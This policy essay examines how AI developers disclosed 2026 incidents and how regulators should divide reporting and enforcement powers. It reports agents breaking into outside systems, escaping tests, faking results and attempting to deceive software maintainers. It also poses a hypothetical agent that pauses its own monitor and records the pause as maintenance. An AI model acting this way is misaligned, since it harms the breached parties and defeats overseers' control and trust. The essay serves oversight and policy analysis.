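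The evaluators read the transcripts in confidence and let OpenAI redact their post, whereas the House members wanted the logs published, which would have made them available to prosecutors, plaintiffs' lawyers, competitors and hackers. OpenAI's refusal is therefore better evidence that developers care about who can pass information on than that they care about the powers of the person asking. A refusal to let the members read the logs in private would have revealed more about OpenAI's attitude to legislators.

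### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic over a flaw that someone else had reported. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5, a version without strict safeguards on hacking and biology, to a small number of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Warnings about their work reportedly prompted the government's order, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Anthropic later said much the same in a statement carried by MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

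The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, not just the foreign users the order covered, and objected the same day. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without a bypass. It had also warned at launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to bypasses. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory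 process based on technical facts.

Many security specialists agreed. Dozens signed an open letter against the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. One of them, Katie Moussouris, had read the research and thought it showed the model doing ordinary defensive work. The Center for AI Safety was more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic had itself judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, officials had reason to worry. Who was right depends on how much the bypass unlocked, and the government never published its evidence.

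Over the next 18 days the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated in private. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. A letter from five senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), dates the end of the controls to 30 June, while the University of Surrey gives 1 July. The two dates may be only hours apart, since MLex reported Anthropic's announcement early on 1 July, London time.

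This could discourage people from reporting flaws. Anthropic lost its best model for more than two weeks over a bypass it considered trivial. Another developer might conclude that officials cannot tell a narrow bypass from a broad one, and so keep the narrow ones to itself. A researcher who wanted a flaw fixed without the product being withdrawn might tell only the developer.

But nobody quoted in these accounts says that the order discouraged reporting, or predicts that it would. Moussouris and the other signatories disputed how serious the flaw was. The senators complained that the process was opaque and unpredictable, and that customers might turn to Chinese models. Anthropic's statement is about the standard of evidence. The worry about reporting is reasonable, but so far it is only an inference from the incentives.

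Anthropic's later conduct also gives little support to the idea that enforcement power discourages candid disclosure. A month after the controls ended, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three other companies, which suggests that the order hadn't frightened it into silence. Disclosing these breaches differs from disclosing a jailbreak found in-house, though, because the breaches had victims. Developers may have become more guarded about jailbreaks since June without anyone outside noticing.

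### Who opened inquiries

Officials reacted to the July disclosures within two weeks. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, and the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked it for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of the month, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

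| Who | When | What they wanted | Can they seek penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | OpenAI to keep its records, stop such tests and protect whistleblowers | Yes, through the courts |
| House subcommittee leaders | 3 August | A briefing from OpenAI | No |
| Casar, Matsui and colleagues | 10 August | Logs and answers from OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | September | An account of OpenAI's failures | No |
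| FTC | Confirmed 30 September | Industry-wide investigation | Yes |
| Australian parliament | October | Testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic | No |

The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI is the best evidence from this period for the fear that candid disclosure leads to enforcement. On 28 July OpenAI volunteered that its models had also used exposed credentials on a few other services. Six days later the attorneys general quoted that passage in their letter and told the company to preserve every document on the subject. They also quoted OpenAI's description of the test and demanded that it stop running such tests. Much of the letter came from OpenAI's own blog, which any company lawyer reading it would notice.

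California has since sued OpenAI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 November that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. It plans legislation next year and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider making it an offence to fail to prevent certain harm by AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the review's findings. In this respect, the public knows less about the government's handling of the incident than about OpenAI's.

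Some headlines announced a duty to report incidents, but the recommendation is only that the government consider one. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the duty has no start date. Head Topics says companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, although the length of the reporting period is still unclear. OpenAI apologised for its late email and received a lot of bad publicity, but it is not expected to face any other consequences. The email also helped prompt a proposal that could lead to penalties for developers in later incidents.

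### The dates and the two positions

OpenAI's early silence suggests that fear of penalties was not the main thing keeping developers quiet. If it had been, developers should have been most open in the spring, before anyone was investigating their agents. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May, before the order against Anthropic, but the company said nothing publicly until July. If the researchers are right about the German website, OpenAI also kept quiet about that in June. Official penalties were a remote prospect at the time, although lawsuits and embarrassment were real risks.

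OpenAI kept disclosing after the attorneys general wrote to it, although the same theory predicts that it would have said less. It gave a technical talk about the incident at a security conference on 6 August, published a long report on 26 August that admitted the signs from May, and notified Australia in September. The FTC may have been investigating throughout. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, although the companies may not have known about it then.

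OpenAI withheld some information after the inquiries began. It did not release the logs, and its reply to Casar acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June" without describing or counting them. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend this mix of disclosure and withholding, because the company controls what its own report emphasises, while a plaintiff could use the logs to write a different account. The threat of enforcement may have affected the form of OpenAI's disclosures more than their number. But nobody seems to have asked for these logs before the inquiries began, so there is no earlier response to compare.

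The rival theory, that developers disclose only what they cannot hide, explains the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI identified itself five days after the victim announced the attack, and when it gave few details, other AI executives publicly demanded more, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. The theory is less convincing for Medicare and for Anthropic's three breaches, where the victims had noticed nothing.

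Its supporters could answer that by August these incidents had become harder to hide. Researchers were looking for traces of rogue agents, and the attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of any earlier intrusion, which made it riskier to say nothing about the Medicare breach. On that reading, the threat of enforcement helped bring the breach to light. But it is equally possible, and just as consistent with the dates, that OpenAI's security team found a hole in a government server and reported it, as security teams normally do.

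There are also too few cases to settle the matter, and they are not independent. Hugging Face's discovery appears to have prompted several developers to review their own logs, so most of the disclosures that followed may have a single cause. OpenAI's retrospective review is the clearest example. The review would probably have found the Medicare breach whatever penalties OpenAI might face, but it might never have happened if Hugging Face had missed the intruder.

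Counting disclosures doesn't help much either. Suppose developers knew of 10 incidents in the spring and disclosed 4, then knew of 30 by the autumn and disclosed 6. Disclosures would have risen by half, but the share of known incidents disclosed would have fallen from 40% to 20%. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases of agents at major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. There is no reliable total to compare that figure with.

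The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of every unauthorised intrusion by its models, including any it has not made public. If a case based on those records reaches open court, outsiders could compare what OpenAI knew with what it chose to tell them.

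## Ways to divide powers over AI developers

A government that wants to hear about near misses and also punish negligence has to decide which office does each job. Four arrangements already exist. Britain's institute, AISI, only does research. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports, demands further information and prepares the fines that the Commission imposes. California sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services and leaves penalties to the attorney general. The US government has given CAISI no powers but keeps it in the Commerce Department, which also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

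AISI can discover a good deal without developers disclosing it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, a Mythos agent looked up the people who maintain a real open-source project, invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. AISI reported these actions even though they happened in its own tests. But it needed the developers' models to run those tests, and such tests could not have revealed what agents had been doing inside OpenAI's training runs since May.

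CAISI is harder to separate from enforcement because it and the export-control bureau both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. If CAISI's staff promise to keep a test result from enforcers, that promise can't bind the Secretary. Moving CAISI to another department would help only if a law also restricted what it could pass on. National security officials would resist such a law because they want the export bureau to know if a model can help someone build a weapon.

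### What EU and American state law require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed sets specific deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code also sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

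California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main terms compare with the EU's as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control of it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer |
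| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass them to other agencies and the federal government |
| Maximum penalty for silence or falsehood | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
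| Credit for cooperation | Commitments under the code count when the Commission sets a fine; no stated discount for self-reporting | None stated; the penalty depends on the severity of the violation |

The European definition, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, requires some harm to have happened, so it usually excludes near misses. California's last category doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the developer first decides whether the increase was material, and officials can't dispute that decision if they never see the case.

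The EU's penalties are far larger than California's. According to the summary of the fines in the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, even for negligently failing to answer a request properly. The longer extract in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that developers can also be fined for refusing to give the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. California's SB 53 penalises only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that expects an honest report to cost it $3 million in lawsuits would save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to pay the penalty. SB 53's protection for employees who take serious safety concerns to the attorney general probably does more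 than its penalty.

Neither law promises leniency to a developer that reports itself. In the European law, this looks like an oversight. When national authorities fine companies under other parts of the act, Article 99 requires them to consider how they learned of the infringement, in particular whether the company reported it. Article 101, which governs fines on developers of general-purpose models, has no such requirement. The Commission could still be lenient, and act legal notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a developer's lawyer would want an assurance about what the Commission will do with the report.

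California also separates the office that receives reports from the one that enforces the law, but it does less to restrict how information moves between them. The Office of Emergency Services cannot sue anyone, but nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from using a report that the office has received. The act names the attorney general among the officials who may pass reports on. The federal law on cyber incidents, by contrast, bars regulators from basing a case on a report alone. California has already sued OpenAI, and if a report to the emergency office is used as evidence in that case, other developers will write shorter reports. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, which should give the public a first indication of how many reports it receives.

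New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

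### The AI Office's first months with fines

The EU is the best place to look for a change in behaviour, because the duty to report began in August 2025 and the power to fine began a year later. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that on 31 July 2026, two days before the power to fine began, a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission privately about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI also notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

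The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the story on 26 August, which fits the earlier date better. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) links the figure of 30 to the safety questions instead, but Mondaq's account is more detailed.

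Those 30 companies count slightly against the theory that developers are more open with officials who can't punish them. Mondaq says they had not taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance talks, which were available while the office still had no power to fine. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's approach in that period as "very cooperative", but that alone didn't get these companies to take part. However, what they stayed silent about was copyright, where they may have had more to lose from rights holders than from the Commission.

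The safety requests followed a voluntary exchange with the Commission. Officials had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of their incidents insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report. By 17 October, Euronews was describing the matter as an investigation of both companies (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Hardwareluxx reported no finding of a breach and no penalty.

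Since then, it has become less clear what OpenAI reports. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that OpenAI also failed to report its agents' takeover of a dormant German website. However, The Next Web, citing Reuters and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, says OpenAI did report the takeover. Regnier's confirmation is the stronger evidence because he is named, but he would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI sent it before or after outsiders exposed the takeover.

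Euractiv infers from the RubyGems case that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. One would expect this from a developer that must report to an office that can fine it, but OpenAI had already kept quiet about RubyGems in May, when no fine was possible. On 16 September, it published a framework for faster internal reporting, along with further cases of misbehaving models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no incident reporting framework at OpenAI the previous November. The summer's embarrassments could explain this improvement as easily as the new power to fine. So far there is no clear sign that companies told the AI Office less once it could punish them, but too little of the record is public to rule it out.

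It is also unclear whether the act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Euronews that the act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* (ai-act-law.eu) refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Many lawyers disagree with the official. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that later incidents may not be. If those lawyers are right, much of what developers tell the AI Office about training runs is still voluntary, and the office has full power to act on it.

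### Proposals for safe harbours and investigators

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was the fullest early plan for sharing safety information with governments. It proposed that developers report incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and failures of their own safeguards to government, outside experts and each other. They would share details of how they train their models only with government. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, so reporting would bring it a benefit that fines cannot provide.

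Kolt and colleagues saw that legal liability would discourage reports, and that a duty to disclose test results might discourage testing. They propose a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", modelled on environmental and financial rules. This could mean only that nobody could sue a developer for the act of sharing, for instance for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or it could mean that the developer would also escape liability for the fault it reports. The environmental rules they cite suggest something closer to the second meaning, which would weaken deterrence. They would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting.

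Their plan is less clear about who should receive the reports. They want recipients to have the legal authority to act, and their American list includes the institute at NIST, the export-control bureau and the FTC. A developer could share some information with only some of these bodies, which might have been enough in 2024 to keep it from the others. After the June order, a developer would want to know whether the others could get it from the recipients.

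Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, including who receives reports, how far a risk must materialise before it is reported, how the law enforces reporting, and whether reporters stay anonymous. If these are separate choices, a law could, for example, require reports of harm but make reports of near misses voluntary, and send the two to different offices.

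The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which an expert group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, recommended requiring developers to report certain serious events and letting users of their models report problems voluntarily. Users' reports serve as a check on developers because they may describe events the developers left out. This check works for harm in the outside world but hardly at all for near misses in a training run, which has no users.

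Private auditors could cover part of that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, an auditor relies largely on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more internal material and assesses the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do the top two levels in practice. The paper also recommends safe harbours for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice, with limits to ensure that someone is still liable for any harm.

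A legislature could extend that conditional approach to the developers. It might cut a penalty by 80% if a developer reports a fault within a week, preserves its logs and lets a second-level auditor confirm that the report is complete. A developer that only sends in a form would get no reduction. This would reward developers for the content of their reports, which the American environmental programmes did badly. It depends on auditors who don't fear losing the client, so someone other than the developer should choose them.

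In the 2010s, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board to investigate AI accidents, with the NTSB as a precedent. METR called for independent root-cause investigations after the Hugging Face incident. Neither proposal by itself settles the two most important questions for an AI board: which records developers must keep for it and which of its findings an enforcer may use.

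### One near miss under three designs

Suppose a developer is training an agent to improve the company's software. The agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to pause the system that monitors the agent, and records the pause as routine maintenance. An engineer notices after 40 minutes and changes the password. Nobody outside the company suffers harm, and four people know what happened.

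They think it had two causes. A logging tool that several other developers also use had written the password in plain text, and a manager had cancelled the nightly review of monitoring alerts to free staff for a release five weeks later. Other companies urgently need to hear about the tool, but the company would rather keep the cancelled review to itself.

In the first design, the country has only an institute like AISI. The developer may well tell the institute about the logging tool, because the institute could help check the repair and warn other companies without naming the source. The developer has little reason to mention the cancelled review. Saying nothing at all would break no law, and the institute's tests of the finished model in five weeks are unlikely to reveal a password that no longer works. Any disclosure would still risk a leak, a lawsuit or action by another agency.

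In the second design, one office receives reports, can demand information and can impose fines. The event probably does not meet the current European definition of a serious incident, so the developer can lawfully keep it quiet. If the legislature extended the duty to near misses, the developer's lawyers would probably send three sentences saying that an agent took an unauthorised action, staff contained it and the developer has changed the password. All of this would be true, but the office would have to guess that there was more to ask about.

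But unlike the institute, this office can write to every developer and ask for a list of all occasions since January on which an agent used a password nobody had given it. An incomplete answer is itself an offence, so the four people who know become a legal risk to the company. The requests of August 2026 show that the AI Office is prepared to question several developers at once. The method works only if the office asks the right question, and once it has the answer, it can use both causes against the company.

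In the third design, a protected investigator works beside a separate enforcer. Developers must by law keep their agents' logs for two years and report defined kinds of near misses to the investigator within 72 hours. The investigator can take the logs and question staff, but it can't punish. No enforcer or court may use what staff tell the investigator. The enforcer can still demand the logs from the developer, and can fine it for failing to report or for destroying records.

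Under this arrangement, the engineer can explain the cancelled review without confessing to the enforcer, but still needs protection from being dismissed by the company. The investigator warns other developers about the tool within days and later publishes an anonymized account of how pressure before a release led to unread alerts. In the earlier near-miss example, the chance of discovery was 2% and disclosure cost the developer 3 million. If random log inspections raise the chance of discovery to 15% and the protection of statements cuts the cost of disclosure to 1 million, a fine of 10 million for silence is enough to make reporting the cheaper choice.

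| | Institute with no powers | One office with every power | Protected investigator beside an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government learns | The faulty tool, if the developer wants help | A short notice, or a full answer if it asks the right question | Both causes, from logs and interviews |
| What other developers learn | The faulty tool, if the institute passes it on | Perhaps nothing until a case ends | The faulty tool within days, the cancelled review later |
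| What the developer risks by reporting | Leaks, lawsuits, action by other agencies | The same, and a fine for the fault | Lawsuits and enforcement based on the logs, but not on staff's explanations |
| What it risks by staying silent | Very little | A fine, if the duty covers near misses or the office has asked | A fine, with inspections that make discovery more likely |

The third design does best in this example partly because it includes more measures. Much of the improvement comes from the duty to keep logs and the random inspections, and a single office could use both. Separating the powers adds the engineer's explanation. Whether that justifies a second office depends on how often the logs fail to show why something happened. In this example, they would show that nobody had read the alerts, but not who had cancelled the review or why.

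### Where the third design could fail

Information can reach the enforcer without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the enforcer reads the investigator's bulletin about passwords in log files. Because there are only a handful of developers, it could demand the relevant logs from each and have a case within a month. A rule that bars only the use of the engineer's statement would allow this. A stricter rule would also bar evidence that the enforcer found because of the statement. American criminal law has such a rule. Since *Kastigar v. United States* in 1972, prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity must prove that their evidence against that witness came from a wholly independent source.

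The stricter rule can make enforcement harder. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on testimony he had given to Congress under immunity. An AI enforcer under such a rule would have to record what it knew and when, and could lose a good case because an official had read a bulletin based on protected disclosures. A middle course seems better for companies. The law could bar the enforcer from using statements, let it use logs however it learned of them, and forbid the investigator's staff to suggest where to look. Some developers would find that protection too weak, but they would still face a fine for staying silent.

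Developers could also abuse the protection. A company that expects trouble might quickly tell the investigator everything, then claim that the enforcer can't pursue any of it. Protecting explanations but not events prevents the crudest version of this, because the enforcer can still get documents that existed before the interview from the company. If the law also waives the penalty for the fault itself, the waiver should cover only events that harmed no outsider and that the developer reported promptly and then fixed. A waiver limited to one use in several years, like the one NASA's receipt gives pilots, would stop protecting a developer that candidly reports the same unread alerts for the fourth time but isn't fixing the problem.

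The problem is harder if the investigator learns of a danger that hasn't passed. Suppose it finds three weeks before the release that the nightly reviews are still suspended and that the new model has begun to hide its actions in the same way. The investigator can't stop the release, and if it tells the body that can, it may seem to have betrayed the people who talked to it. California instead requires the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule is sensible, but it fails if the developer doesn't agree that the risk is imminent.

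The investigator therefore needs its own duty to warn. It could pass on the hazard, the evidence from the logs and the step that would remove the hazard, without saying who told it what. The engineer's account is seldom needed to justify stopping a release, so warnings need not make staff much less candid. The body that receives the warning must also have the power to act on it. The Next Web points out that the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model since 2 August. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents, was still in committee in September. The statute should set the threshold for a warning, because staff who suspect that the investigator will find "imminent danger" whenever a minister is worried will treat it as part of the enforcer.

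The last weakness matters most to Britain and Australia. A protected investigator in London could demand logs from a company whose servers, engineers and lawyers are all in California, and the company could refuse. The EU deals with this partly by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the bloc, but this works only because the company wants to sell there. If a country accounts for 4% of a developer's worldwide revenue, a fine of 3% of that revenue would equal three-quarters of a year's sales in the country, and the company might pay it. If the country accounts for 1%, the same fine would equal three years of sales, and the company could reasonably leave instead. A small state that copies European fines may therefore drive developers out if it imposes them.

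The state could require developers to report incidents that affect its own citizens or public bodies. This narrower duty is easier to defend and comply with than a general right to inspect training runs in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they would welcome a reporting duty in Australia. The state could also make cooperation with its investigator a condition of government contracts, though this would affect only companies that want those contracts.

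Aviation also has an international agreement for sharing investigations, which AI so far lacks. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered have a right to take part. A similar agreement for AI would have let an Australian investigator sit with American colleagues while they read the logs of the agent that got into the Medicare portal. It would need the consent of the US government, which was willing to interrupt even AISI's testing in the autumn.
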